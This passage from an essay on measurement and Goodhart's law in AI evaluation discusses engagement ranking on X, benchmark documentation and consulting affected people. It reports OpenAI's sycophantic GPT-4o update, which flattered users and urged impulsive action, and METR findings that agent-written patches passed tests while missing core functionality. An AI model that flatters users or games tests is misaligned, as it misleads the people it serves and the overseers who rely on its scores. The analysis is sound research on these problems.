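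People mostly liked and reposted posts that matched their values. Their replies tracked their values much less closely, and for Democrats the correlation was slightly negative. X gives a predicted reply up to 27 times the weight of a predicted like. Epstein and colleagues therefore suggest that Democrats reply to posts to argue with them, and that the algorithm responds by showing them more such posts. They have not tested this explanation causally, and the evidence about replies is limited, because replies made up only 6.8% of engagement. That would be about 65 of the 961 labelled likes, reposts and replies.

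If this explanation is right, X could help its users considerably by interpreting replies better, since the main fault is that engagement mismeasures what they want. The fault affecting relations between political parties is more plausibly an omission, because engagement could measure what readers want perfectly and still leave out how they come to feel about their neighbours.

In the formal model of omitted attributes, sacrificing an omitted good frees resources for the others, but it isn't clear that Twitter had to accept hostility in exchange for engagement. Milli and colleagues cite an experiment by Piccardi and colleagues in which moving hostile posts down the feed did not reduce how much people liked and shared posts. They also cite a study of Facebook and Instagram that changed people's feeds for up to three months and found no significant effect on political polarisation. The immediate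 feelings recorded in the audit may therefore not last, although a study of individual users would not detect any effect of the ranking on what everyone writes.

### Rating a chatbot's answers

OpenAI trains the models behind ChatGPT partly by reinforcement learning. A model writes responses to a prompt, OpenAI rates them with several reward signals, and training makes highly rated responses more likely. OpenAI's engineers choose the signals and how much weight each gets. In April 2025 the company released an update to GPT-4o, one of these models, that made it sycophantic. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

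The update had added a reward signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons under ChatGPT's answers. This feedback is often useful, because a thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong. But suppose a man asks whether he should put his savings into his cousin's restaurant. He may press thumbs-up if the model calls the idea brave and generous, and press nothing if it asks how much the restaurant owes. The button records how he felt about the answer at the time, but not whether he lost the money a year later.

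OpenAI thinks that the changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It has not published the weights, so the scores here are hypothetical. If a candid answer scores 8 on the primary signal and 4 on user ratings, and a flattering one scores 6 and 9, the candid answer ranks higher on the primary signal alone, but the flattering one ranks higher when the two are weighted equally.

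| Weight on the primary signal | Weight on user ratings | Candid answer | Flattering answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.1 | **7.6** | 6.3 |
| 0.6 | 0.4 | 6.4 | **7.2** |

The update reversed the order, though nobody had decided that candour was unimportant. The Model Spec, OpenAI's published statement of how its models should behave, explicitly discourages sycophancy.

The company evaluated the new model's mathematics, coding, chat and personality, ran safety tests that focused on malicious users, and tried the model with a small number of real users. Most of the results looked good, and the trial users seemed to like the model. But the trial relied on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, usage patterns and comparisons between answers. A model trained to win approval tends to do well in a trial that measures approval, so the trial was likely to miss the sycophancy that the new signal encouraged.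 None of the tests required for release measured sycophancy.

Experts at the company also tried the model by hand. Some said that its behaviour "felt" slightly off, and some worried about its tone and style, though none explicitly flagged sycophancy. OpenAI had to weigh their impressions against its figures, and it released the model because the trial users had responded well. It later called this the wrong decision. The problem was obvious by the Sunday after the release. The company changed the model's standing instructions that night and began to restore the previous version on Monday.

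It then promised to test for sycophancy before each release, give more weight to hands-on testing and let some users opt in to trying new models early. It also said it would treat behaviour problems as grounds for blocking a release even when it couldn't measure them precisely and the trial results looked good. That last change gives a formal role to the unrecorded judgement of the experts, who had noticed something that didn't show in the recorded signals.

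OpenAI's first explanation, in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), was that it had focused too much on short-term feedback. This fits the omission model, since the feedback buttons didn't record how a conversation affects someone later. But the model's theorem is about goods the proxy leaves out entirely, and by OpenAI's account the primary signal still gave candour some weight. The case is better evidence that a good can suffer when its relative weight falls.

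Even that conclusion depends on the company's own account, which it called an early assessment. The company had changed several things at once, including how the model used fresher data and its memory of past conversations, and published no figures on how much each change contributed. No outsider has had the kind of access to this update that researchers had to the health-cost algorithm.

Sycophancy also appeared before anyone added thumbs-up data to GPT-4o. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) describes early work by Perez and colleagues, who found that larger models more often repeat the answer a user seems to prefer. The thumbs-up data may have amplified a tendency that training on other data had already produced.

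Researchers have since developed several measures of different forms of sycophancy. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (2026), which tracks sycophancy through the stages of training, measures how often a model abandons a correct answer when the user objects, how often it agrees with the user's opinions on philosophy, politics and language technology, and how often it excessively protects the user's self-image. A model could refuse to change a correct answer about the boiling point of water and still assure a man that he was right to skip his sister's wedding. An evaluation OpenAI adopts will therefore miss some forms of sycophancy unless it combines several of these measures.

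How a chatbot is accessed matters as well. *Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models* (2026) tests four chatbots, including ChatGPT-5.3, on forum posts whose writers other readers had judged to be at fault. It scores whether the chatbot validates the writer, and compares answers from the ordinary app with those from the interface that programmers use. If the rates of validation differ, as the title states, a developer who tests only through the programmers' interface could misjudge what most users receive.

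*The Social Sycophancy Scale* (2026) offers a measure of sycophancy that people or language models can apply. Three language models used it to rate chatbots that researchers had set up to be high or low in sycophancy, and they could tell the two kinds apart on every part of the scale. That is a fairly easy test, because the chatbots were made to differ. By contrast, OpenAI's experts found the April update only slightly off.

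*When Helpfulness Becomes Sycophancy* (2026) cites a March 2026 paper in *Science* by Myra Cheng and colleagues on the harm sycophancy does. According to its title, sycophantic AI "decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence". A count of thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings would not measure either effect.

### Passing the tests and satisfying the maintainers

Programmers write automated tests to check that software does what it should, and developers of AI agents can use these tests to score code with little effort. The maintainers of a software project, who decide which changes to accept, also care whether the code is readable and documented. METR has compared these two standards twice.

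METR's *Research Update* (2025) reports on an agent using Claude 3.7 Sonnet that attempted 18 real tasks from two large open-source projects. The original developers had needed 1.3 hours per task on average. The agent passed all of the developers' tests in 38% (±19 percentage points) of its attempts. METR's staff then reviewed 15 attempts by hand and judged that none was ready to merge, including the four that had passed every test.

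| Fault | Among the 11 attempts that failed the tests | Among the 4 that passed |
|---|---|---|
| Core function missing or wrong | 100% | 25% |
| Too few tests of its own | 91% | 100% |
| Documentation missing or poor | 89% | 75% |
| Faults in formatting or typing | 73% | 75% |
| Other problems with code quality | 64% | 50% |

The first row covers what the tests are supposed to check. One attempt passed even though its core function was wrong, which is an error in the measure. The other rows cover faults that the tests don't check for, and these were about as common in passing attempts as in failing ones. Only four attempts passed, though, so each one accounts for 25 percentage points. The reviewers also weren't maintainers of either project. They estimated that each of the four would need about 26 minutes' work to become acceptable.

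For METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), four maintainers from three projects reviewed 296 patches that five models had written for 95 issues in SWE-bench Verified. This benchmark contains 500 issues from open-source Python projects, and a model's score is the share of its patches that pass the tests. The maintainers also reviewed 47 patches by human programmers that the projects had merged. METR did not tell them who had written each patch.

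The maintainers accepted only 68% of the human patches, so their judgement is also a noisy measure of whether a patch is good enough. METR adjusted for this by dividing each model's acceptance rate by 68%, so a model with 34% of its patches accepted would score 50%. After the adjustment, the models scored on average 24 percentage points lower with the maintainers than with the tests, and about half of the patches that had passed the tests would not be merged. Without the adjustment, the gap was 35 points.

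Some of the rejected patches had poor style or didn't follow the project's conventions, which the tests don't check. Others failed to fix the issue or broke other code, and the tests missed these functional faults. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* page now labels the benchmark "Flawed". Its flaws can make models look better or worse than they are, and a test that rejects correct code makes them look worse. METR looked for such rejections in a small sample and found them for only one of 27 issues.

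METR gives other reasons not to treat the gap as a limit on the models' abilities. Each model had one attempt, whereas a human programmer usually revises a patch after the maintainers comment. Better instructions might have fixed many of the style problems. The newest model in the study was Claude Sonnet 4.5, and later models might do better.

The omission model predicts that pushing up test scores will lower code quality once a system has used up its slack, but METR's comparison of successive models gives little sign of this. Between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4, many patches went from failing the tests to failing only on quality, and between Opus 4 and Sonnet 4.5 the main improvement was in quality itself. The maintainers' acceptance rate did seem to rise about 10 points a year more slowly than the test score, but this result is statistically weak, and it is weaker still when the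 comparison includes only models that were the best available at release.

Developers may also have trained these models to write good code by other means, such as ratings from people or other models. METR doesn't know how much of each model's training used automated tests. In the 2025 study the agent never saw the tests, so it could not have tailored its code to them. These studies clearly show that a test score omits much of what maintainers want, but they are much weaker evidence that optimising the score made the omitted qualities worse.

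### An experiment that could separate the causes

In *EvalSafetyGap*, a survey of 373 studies, Ulurmak and Kurban (2026) warn against diagnosing a variant of Goodhart's law from its symptoms. Several mechanisms can produce the same high score and the same disappointing results, so a researcher who says that a proxy failed in a particular way needs evidence of the mechanism.

The omission model's most distinctive prediction is that true value peaks while the proxy keeps rising, and none of these cases could show that. The audit compared one ranking with no ranking, OpenAI described one update, and METR's five models differed in many ways besides how heavily they had been trained on tests.

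Programming would be the easiest domain to study. Researchers could train copies of one model to pass tests for different lengths of time. They would separately vary whether they had repaired the tests to catch wrong solutions and whether the reward also included a rating of code quality. Maintainers would judge patches from every stage without knowing which copy wrote them. Before any of this, the researchers should simply ask the original model for tidy, documented code.

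| Main cause of the gap | Longer training on tests alone | Repairing the tests | Rewarding quality as well |
|---|---|---|---|
| The tests omit quality | Quality eventually falls | Quality still falls | Quality recovers |
| The tests contain errors | More wrong solutions pass | Fewer wrong solutions pass | Wrong solutions still pass |
| Nobody asked for quality | Quality stays about the same | Quality stays about the same | Quality improves, but so would asking |

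More than one row could be true, as METR's mixture of rejections suggests. The researchers would also need to train for long enough, because if quality hadn't fallen by the end, they couldn't tell whether it would fall with more training.

The same design would work for a chatbot. OpenAI could train versions of one model that differ only in the weight given to thumbs-up data, starting from zero, and ask users to rate each conversation immediately and again a month later. If the gap between the two ratings grew as the weight increased, the thumbs-up data would be missing something users care about. X could randomly vary how much a predicted reply counts in its ranking, then ask people what they want to see and how they feel about their political opponents. A university team could run the programming experiment on a model whose weights are public, but only the companies can change the reward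 behind ChatGPT or the ranking on X.

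## Making the choices explicit and testing them

A company that ran these experiments would learn that its measure had failed only after training systems on it. The people who design a measure can examine it earlier, and much more cheaply. Alexandrova proposes three rules for scientists who make mixed claims, whose definitions presuppose a value judgement:

1. Unearth the value judgements in the methods and measures.
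2. Check whether the finding survives disagreement about those values.
3. If it doesn't, consult the people concerned.

The rules aim at procedural objectivity, which depends on how people reach a result, not on whether the result is free of values. On this view, a community has reason to trust the values in a measure if its members could inspect and challenge them. She wrote the rules for the science of well-being and expects that other subjects may need amended versions. The rules carry over to AI evaluation fairly easily, because the claim that one chatbot is safer than another depends on a definition of safety, much as claims about well-being depend on a definition of well-being.

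### Questions for the makers of a dataset

Sometimes one sentence is enough to state a value judgement, as when a psychologist writes in her methods section that she takes well-being to be happiness. This is harder when researchers have no definition. Alexandrova gives the example of an index of child well-being that combines infant mortality, vaccination, school attendance and a few other statistics. Researchers use these as signs of child well-being, not as a definition of it, and usually don't say what it is. Alexandrova also wants scientists to acknowledge that there are other definitions, and that people who prefer them may disagree about values, not just about which measure is more convenient.

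*Datasheets for Datasets* (Gebru, Morgenstern and colleagues, 2018) gives engineers a standard form for describing datasets. The idea comes from electronics, where every component has a datasheet listing its operating characteristics and recommended uses. The form's several dozen questions for dataset creators cover motivation, composition, collection, processing, uses, distribution and maintenance. Creators should read the questions before they collect anything, while they can still change their plans. Gebru and colleagues oppose automating the answers because they want creators to reflect on what they are doing.

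Suppose the analyst fills in a datasheet for his chat log, in which he counted a chat as helpful if the customer closed it within five minutes. The datasheet's questions are shortened here.

| Question | The analyst's answer |
|---|---|
| For what purpose did you create the dataset? | To measure how helpful our assistant is |
| What data does each instance consist of? | The times at which a chat opened and closed |
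| Is any information missing from individual instances? | 212 chats have no closing time because the browser crashed |
| Are there any errors or sources of noise? | Few, since the clock is right to the second |
| Are there tasks for which nobody should use it? | Identifying individual customers |

He has answered honestly, but a reader still wouldn't learn that he could have recorded whether the assistant solved the customer's problem. The question about missing information covers gaps in the rows, such as the absent closing times, but not columns that nobody created. He could mention the missing column when answering another question, about anything in the composition or collection that might affect future uses, but only if he thinks of it himself. None of the questions asks why the creators recorded these features or what else they could have recorded.

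Gebru and colleagues say that a datasheet can't demonstrate construct validity, though it may contain enough information to show that validity is lacking. A careful reader of this datasheet would notice that the dataset is meant to measure helpfulness but its only data are two times.

They also ask whether the creators saved the raw data for uses they didn't foresee, and where to find it. If the creators of the Adult dataset had answered this, researchers would not have had to track down the survey behind it.

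Two extra questions would cover most of what the analyst left unsaid: why he recorded these features and not others, and what he cares about that isn't in the data. He might answer that the times were already on file and that nobody had the budget to read transcripts. His managers would then know that he hadn't judged speed more important than solving problems. But he can only list omissions he has noticed. If it never occurred to him that customers might believe a wrong answer and leave happy, someone else will have to point that out.

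### Questions for the makers of a benchmark

Blili-Hamelin and Hancox-Li argue that the makers of benchmarks should document their values as well as think about them. Percy Liang and colleagues at Stanford University made an early attempt at something like this with HELM (Holistic Evaluation of Language Models), released in 2022. They set out a broad range of scenarios (uses of a language model, such as answering questions or summarising documents) and metrics (qualities that people might want). From these they chose 16 core scenarios and seven metrics: accuracy, calibration (whether a model's confidence matches how often it is right), robustness, fairness, bias, toxicity and efficiency. They explained that they had chosen for coverage and feasibility, and listed gaps, including questions in neglected dialects of English and metrics for trustworthiness.

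Drawing a grid of uses and qualities before filling in part of it made the gaps easier to see, because they showed up as empty cells. But the grid still reflects the designers' idea of what people might use a model for, so a use they never thought of doesn't even appear as an empty cell.

*BetterBench*, by Reuel, Hardy and colleagues, turns good practice into a checklist of 46 criteria, drawn up after a literature review and interviews with more than 20 policymakers, developers, users and researchers. It scores 24 benchmarks at 0, 5, 10 or 15 on each criterion. Some of the criteria come close to requiring benchmark makers to explain why an ability was worth testing, which the recommendations from the review of 445 benchmarks did not. Makers should explain how knowing about the tested concept helps in the real world, give a rationale for their tasks, and document their limitations and "assumptions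 of normative properties". The checklist has no separate entry for abilities that the makers considered and left out, but they could list those under limitations.

As an example, Reuel and colleagues filled in the checklist for BetterBench itself. In the version they submitted for review, they answered "yes" to the entry on normative assumptions but left the justification blank, which may have been a slip. They did state some of their value judgements elsewhere. For instance, they chose not to score benchmarks on positionality statements, in which researchers describe how their background may have influenced their work, because they didn't want to press anyone to disclose sensitive personal information.

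Reuel and colleagues acknowledge that their criteria all count equally even though some matter more than others. Comments in the code therefore count for as much as a statement of normative assumptions. A benchmark that met every documentation criterion except the one on normative assumptions would still average well over 10, which they regard as reasonably good.

Scoring can also reward the wrong thing within a single question. Under the rubric in *AI Data Development* (2025), a datasheet gets 1 point for a clearly stated purpose, 0 for a vague one and −1 for none. The analyst's "to measure how helpful our assistant is" is clear, so it would probably get the full point whether or not the dataset suits that purpose.

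*Measuring the Machine* (Johnson, 2026), a doctoral thesis on evaluating generative AI, sets out a procedure for questioning evaluators more directly about their values. They map their worldview, state their main hypothesis and normative position, and mark what they can and can't observe. Then they list the proxies they are assuming and explain how they will weight the prompts and compare the results. The analyst would have to write down that he was using chat length as a proxy for help, and a manager who read that could object.

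### When filling in the form becomes a routine

People can answer every question in a datasheet and still disclose little. Gebru and colleagues ask who funded a dataset because they want funders' interests to be visible. *Lean Finder* (2025), a paper about a search tool for mathematicians who write computer-checkable proofs, includes a datasheet based on their questions. It says the dataset had "research funding for developing novel applications of LLMs in formal mathematics" but doesn't name a funder. The name may have been withheld for peer review, since the datasheet also describes the creators as anonymous. But without it, readers can't check for conflicts of interest.

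When Gebru and colleagues tested their draft questions with product teams at two large American technology companies, the teams tended to avoid answering the section on legal and ethical considerations. Gebru and colleagues removed the section and put such questions with the stage of work they concerned. They also reworded questions to discourage one-word answers. This suggests that people should be asked about values when they make the choice. For example, an engineer who adds a column to a database could give a reason for it in the same window, while he still remembers the alternatives.

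Companies have a further reason to be vague. Gebru and colleagues note that datasheets take time and can expose a company to legal risk. If a firm writes "we knew this score ignored our customers' debts and used it anyway", anyone who later sues the firm can use that sentence as evidence.

Evaluators can make empty answers less likely by asking for a statement that could turn out to be wrong. "We considered the limitations of our measure" is hard to check. The analyst could instead make a prediction that someone else can check, by writing that he expects few customers who close a chat quickly to phone afterwards, and that he will drop the measure if more than a fifth of them do so within a week.

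### A ranking that depends on the weights

People who have stated their value judgements may find that they don't need to agree on them. Alexandrova hopes that the best measures of child well-being capture conditions that help children grow up happier, healthier and better connected to others. If so, a finding based on them should hold whether someone thinks well-being is happiness, life satisfaction or flourishing. She calls this "objectivity on the cheap". It isn't always possible because, as the research on income showed, money can improve people's evaluation of their lives without improving their emotions.

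Suppose a firm compares two language models on task success and on admitting uncertainty. Model A completes 90 of every 100 tasks that can be done, and when a question has no answer that it could know, it says so 50 times in 100. Model B scores 78 and 74. Let $w$ be the weight on task success, with the rest of the weight on admitting uncertainty:

$$S_A = 90w + 50(1-w), \qquad S_B = 78w + 74(1-w)$$

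| Weight on task success | Model A | Model B | First place |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 70 | **76** | B |
| 2/3 | 76.7 | 76.7 | Tie |
| 0.8 | **82** | 77.2 | A |

A tester who publishes only the equally weighted scores will announce that B is better, and one who prefers weights of 0.8 and 0.2 will announce that A is. They have the same data. Model A leads by 12 points on task success and trails by 24 on admitting uncertainty, so the order flips when $12w = 24(1-w)$. In general, if one model leads by $d_1$ on the first measure and the other leads by $d_2$ on the second, the flip point is

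$$w^{\star} = \frac{d_2}{d_1 + d_2}$$

which here is 24/36, or two-thirds. The tester can therefore replace the single ranking with a sentence: "Model A ranks first if task success carries more than two-thirds of the weight, and otherwise model B does." In other words, A is the better choice for anyone who thinks a point of task success is worth more than two points of admitting uncertainty.

The tester should also give a range for the flip point, because the scores contain error. If A's true lead on task success is between 7 and 17 points, and B's true lead on uncertainty is between 18 and 30, the flip point is between 0.51 and 0.81. Someone who weights the two measures equally can still choose B, but someone who gives task success 70% of the weight can't tell from this test which model to prefer.

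Some comparisons have no flip point. A third model that scores 70 on both measures is worse than B on each, so it ranks below B whatever the weights. A tester can report this result without taking a view on how much honesty about uncertainty matters, which is the cheap objectivity that Alexandrova describes.

However, people can disagree about more than weights. Suppose model D scores 84 for task success and 60 for admitting uncertainty. It beats A only when task success has less than 62.5% of the weight, and beats B only when it has more than 70%, so D never comes first. But a buyer who requires at least 80 for task success and at least 55 for admitting uncertainty would have to choose D, since A fails one requirement and B fails the other. The report should therefore include the separate scores, because a tester who reports only which model wins under which weights would lead this buyer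 to ignore the only model she can use.

### Separating facts from values in the weights

A flip point also depends on the scale. Suppose the tester decides that any model could score 40 on admitting uncertainty by guessing, and rescales that measure so that 40 becomes 0 and 100 stays the same. Model A's 50 becomes 16.7 and model B's 74 becomes 56.7. The gap grows from 24 to 40 points, so the flip point rises from 0.67 to 0.77, although neither model's answers have changed. Readers therefore need to know the scale before they can choose a sensible weight.

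The choice is easier to think about if the tester counts mistakes. The next table covers 1,000 hypothetical requests to each of two organisations, a firm and a library. Most of the firm's requests are ordinary tasks, while half of the library's are questions that the model can't know the answer to. A model that doesn't admit uncertainty when it can't know the answer is assumed to give a false one.

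| | Firm (900 ordinary tasks, 100 unanswerable questions) | Library (500 of each) |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks that A fails to complete | 90 | 50 |
| Tasks that B fails to complete | 198 | 110 |
| False answers from A | 50 | 250 |
| False answers from B | 26 | 130 |
| B is better if one false answer is worse than | 4.5 failed tasks | half a failed task |

At the firm, B fails 108 more tasks and gives 24 fewer false answers, so the managers should prefer it only if a false answer is more than 4.5 times as bad as a failed task. The librarians should prefer B even if they think a false answer is slightly less serious than a failed task. The managers and the librarians could therefore have identical values and rightly choose different models.

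The share of unanswerable questions is a fact that each organisation can look up in its own records. How much worse it is to be misled than to get no help is at least partly a value judgement. A single weight of 0.8 combines the two, so someone who objects to the weight can't tell whether she disagrees with the tester about the facts or about what matters.

Before anyone argues about values, testers should also check that the results hold when the wording changes. In 2022, Johnson asked LaMDA, a Google model, about the importance of family in several nearly equivalent ways, using "important", "not important" and "unimportant", and its answers diverged. For her own benchmark, she averages over sets of paraphrases. A tester using only one wording could easily mistake an effect of the word "unimportant" for an attitude to families.

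### Does this leave the reader to choose?

A hospital manager who asks which model to buy may not welcome a flip point, because she wanted expert advice and the tester has left her to decide. The problem is worse with ten measures, because the single flip point becomes a set of combinations too large for anyone to take in.

A manager choosing a model may struggle to use ten columns of scores published without guidance. But a tester who publishes a single ranking instead makes a value judgement for her without telling her what it was. The tester can do better by describing a few kinds of user, recommending a model for each, and stating how serious a mistake is assumed to be for that user. The manager can then find the user most like herself. If she disagrees with the assumption, she can see how much it would have to change to alter the recommendation.

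She can't do this if the tester has published only the overall score. Suppose the 100 tasks in the example are 60 programming tasks and 40 letters to landlords and public offices. Model A completed 58 of the programming tasks and 32 of the letters, for a total of 90. Model B completed 42 and 36, for a total of 78. A charity that helps tenants needs only the letters, where B succeeded 90% of the time and A only 80%. The charity would need the results for each task to see that B is the better choice, because the totals favour A.

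*AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* (2026) argues for publishing benchmark results question by question. Testers produce these results every time they run a benchmark, but usually throw them away after computing the average. Other researchers can use them to look for faulty questions, check whether the questions measure what they are supposed to, and see whether an improvement came from real progress or from a test that had become too easy. To show that this is practical, the paper introduces OpenEval, an archive of more than 10.7 million responses from 444 models to more than 160,000 questions. Each record keeps the original question separate from the exact prompt the model received, and includes the model's settings, response and scores.

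The paper is about validity, but the same records would also let the charity apply its own weights. HELM's creators had already published the prompts and the models' answers, and some other projects release such details in less standard forms. OpenEval converts records like these to one format, so a reader doesn't need to write new software for each benchmark.

If testers publish their questions, developers may train their models on them, deliberately or by accident. The paper describes this problem as manageable compared with the harm from decisions based on poorly validated scores. A tester who disagrees could keep the wording secret and publish each result with a label such as "letter, housing, Portuguese". The charity could still reweight the results, but it couldn't check whether the questions were good.

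### A stated omission is still an omission

Changing how a test's results are weighted can't make up for questions the test leaves out. If it contains no letters in Welsh, the charity can't learn how well the models write Welsh, however it weights the other results. HELM's note about neglected dialects of English leaves their speakers in a similar position. They know the scores may not apply to them, which is better than assuming they do, but not how well any model would serve them.

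A note about what a score omits has even less effect once someone uses the score as a proxy objective. A person who reads "this score does not cover community well-being" can take it into account, but the sentence has no effect on training unless someone changes the reward, the data or the rules for stopping. In the formal model of omitted attributes, the robot drives everything outside the proxy to its minimum, whether or not the designers documented the omissions.

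So developers who list something valuable that their proxy omits should also say what they will do about it. They could test it separately and stop training if it declines, give someone a veto, or update the proxy over time. If they decide to do nothing, they should say that too. The managers who forgot about privacy would then have to write that they were prepared to let an assistant leak customers' addresses, and they would probably change their minds.

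### Asking the people affected

Where a result does depend on disputed values, Alexandrova thinks the people concerned should help choose between them. Her main example is the United Kingdom's national measure of well-being. Between 2010 and 2012 the Office for National Statistics ran an inquiry called "What matters to you?", in which it published its proposed list of things to measure and asked the public whether the list was complete, whether each part had the right scope, and whether the balance between objective and subjective measures was right. People could reply through an online questionnaire, which the office advertised by letter, at public events and on its website.

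The final measure included happiness, life satisfaction and a sense of meaning, along with objective indicators such as life expectancy and educational achievement. The office dealt with disagreement among experts by including as many items as was practical. That covered most people's concerns, but it didn't settle how much each one counts, so a minister still has to choose when two conflict.

Alexandrova would like to go further and hold deliberative polls, a method that political scientists developed for questions of public policy. The organisers brief a representative sample of the public on the evidence, have trained moderators lead small-group discussions, and measure the participants' views before and afterwards. To choose a definition of well-being, she would include scholars with different theories, the researchers who collect the data, the officials who will use it and a sample of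 the people whom it will affect. The researchers belong there because they have relevant knowledge, as the psychologists who study orphans do, and the people affected belong there because governments can use measurements of well-being to control them.

She and the social scientist Mark Fabian later developed this into a case for coproduction, in which researchers and the people affected make a measure together. Alexandrova and Fabian think it is more responsible, especially in public policy, to make the value judgement in a thick concept through a legitimate political process that includes everyone with a stake in the research. The alternatives they consider are for scientists to make the judgement themselves or to turn the concept into a technical term, so that "well-being" just means whatever the questionnaire records. To show that such a process is feasible, they worked with Turn2us, a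 British anti-poverty charity, to produce a concept of thriving.

The technical option has a drawback for AI. A developer can define "harmless" as a score above 90 on their own test, but a mother who reads that a chatbot is harmless will take the word in its ordinary sense.

Coproduction can also improve a measure for reasons unrelated to rights. Suppose a charity wants to evaluate a chatbot for a teenagers' helpline. An engineer might count a conversation that ends after thirty seconds as a failure. The teenagers might tell him that they often close the window because a parent has walked in, and that they care a great deal about being able to resume the conversation later, which he had left out because he didn't know about it.

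### From consulting people to representing them

PRISM, a dataset that Hannah Rose Kirk and colleagues released in 2024, records what 1,500 people from 75 countries wanted from chatbots. The participants included samples meant to represent the United Kingdom and the United States. They described their backgrounds and preferences, then held 8,011 conversations with 21 language models and rated the replies. The main change from earlier datasets of ratings is that each rating links to a profile of the person who gave it, so researchers can check whether a model that does well on average is also popular with particular groups, such as older or religious people.

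The researchers designed the PRISM study, and the participants judged the models' answers. A participant could give a reply a low score, but she couldn't use the score to say that the researchers should have asked about something else. In the four-level framework, people who rate answers contribute to the instrument, whereas the people Alexandrova wants to consult would contribute to the definition.

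In *Computational Hermeneutics*, Kommers, Ahnert and colleagues (2026) give a different reason for making people a regular part of evaluation. They argue that much of what people ask generative AI to produce, such as poems, letters and songs, has no single correct version, and that people from different communities can reasonably interpret the same text in different ways. They recommend that benchmarks be iterative instead of one-off, include people as well as machines, and measure the cultural context as well as the output. This approach suits a eulogy much better than a tax return, which has to be right whoever reads it. A family's judgement of a eulogy depends on who died and what the relatives already know, and a fixed answer key can't include that.

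Consulting people is expensive, so some researchers use existing surveys. Johnson built a benchmark from the World Values Survey, which asks people in many countries the same questions about religion, family and politics. She compared the spread of a model's answers with that of people's answers in each country. On a question about having homosexual neighbours, PaLM, an older Google model, gave answers closest to those of people in Russia and Vietnam and furthest from those of people in the Netherlands. She aims to describe whose values a model's answers resemble, without declaring any of those values correct.

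Such a comparison is informative but a limited substitute for consultation. The survey asked people whom they would like as neighbours, not how a chatbot should talk about the matter, and a person may well want a chatbot to be more tolerant than she is.

### Someone still decides whom to ask

The choice of whom to consult can determine the result. An evaluation of the helpline might put great weight on alerting the family if it consulted only parents, and on secrecy if it consulted only teenagers.

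Bergman, Hendricks and colleagues (2023), in *Representation in AI Evaluations*, show that even using a representative sample requires deciding what and whom a test should represent. They compare this to compressing a photograph of deep space. A program can shrink the file by blurring the darkness between the stars and keeping the galaxies sharp, but an astronomer who studies the darkness would lose the detail they need.

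One example from Bergman and colleagues is a filter for hate speech in Portuguese, which its developers want to use worldwide. A random sample of posts would be overwhelmingly Brazilian, because Brazil has the most speakers and produces the most text. But the same word can mean a queue in Portugal and be a slur in Brazil, and political insults in Angola or Mozambique may depend on local events. The researchers therefore argue that the number of examples from each community should depend on how differently people there use hate speech, as well as on the community's size.

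Sample size matters even if a developer looks at each country separately. If a random sample of 1,000 posts includes 50 from Mozambique and the filter judges 60% of them correctly, the standard error is about 7 percentage points, so the true figure could easily be below 50% or above 70%. With 250 posts, the standard error would be about 3 points. A developer who samples in proportion to population has in effect decided to know much less about how well the filter works in Mozambique.

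Few dataset makers discuss these choices, at least in the sample Bergman and colleagues reviewed. Of 32 papers from a 2022 conference track on datasets and benchmarks, only four made any claim about representation. In the same sample, 34% of papers built on or combined existing datasets, and 31% collected data from the web.

Consultation is useful even though someone has to choose whom to ask, because some choices are better than others. A helpline that consults parents and leaves out teenagers has made a mistake, which anyone can point out once the organisers publish who took part. If both groups take part and still disagree, the organisers can report both sets of weights and the point at which the ranking flips, rather than claim a consensus.

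Alexandrova doesn't claim to have solved these problems. She leaves the voting rules to the participants, and she admits that the mix of scientists and lay people and the balance of power between them will affect the outcome. She also concedes that such exercises are expensive and may not be worth it. They surely aren't worth it for a benchmark that ranks chess programs, but the case for them is much stronger when a score is used to decide which patients get a nurse.

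### Whether decisions change

People can document their choices and consult others without doing anything differently. According to Gebru and colleagues, Microsoft, Google and IBM had begun piloting datasheets within product teams by early 2020, and academic researchers had published datasheets with their data. This shows that people were willing to write datasheets. To show that writing one improves a dataset, researchers would need to compare what teams record when they answer a datasheet's questions before collecting data with what they record when they answer afterwards.

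Knowing about a dataset's weakness may not be enough to make researchers stop using it. *AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* reports that RealToxicityPrompts, a test of whether language models produce offensive text, could no longer distinguish between several versions of GPT by 2023, yet researchers went on using it widely beyond 2024. Reuel and colleagues similarly observe that the developers of GPT-4, Claude 3 and Gemini reported results on both MMLU, a test of general knowledge, and GPQA, a test of expert science, without mentioning any difference in quality. In Reuel and colleagues' assessment, MMLU had the lowest overall score, 5.5 out of 15, and GPQA scored 11.0. The developers announced their results before the assessment existed, so they can't have ignored it.

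The national statistics office ended up with a broad measure after consulting the public, but the final list alone doesn't show which items are there because of the public and which the experts would have included anyway.

The health-cost algorithm is a clearer case. By comparing three targets, the researchers in effect tested whether the result depended on the choice of what to measure, and the manufacturer then worked with them on a new target. OpenAI also changed its release rules after users had seen the harm from its sycophantic update. In both cases, someone had shown a specific harm to people who could change the measure. A note deep in a datasheet that medical costs are an imperfect guide to health might not have had the same effect.
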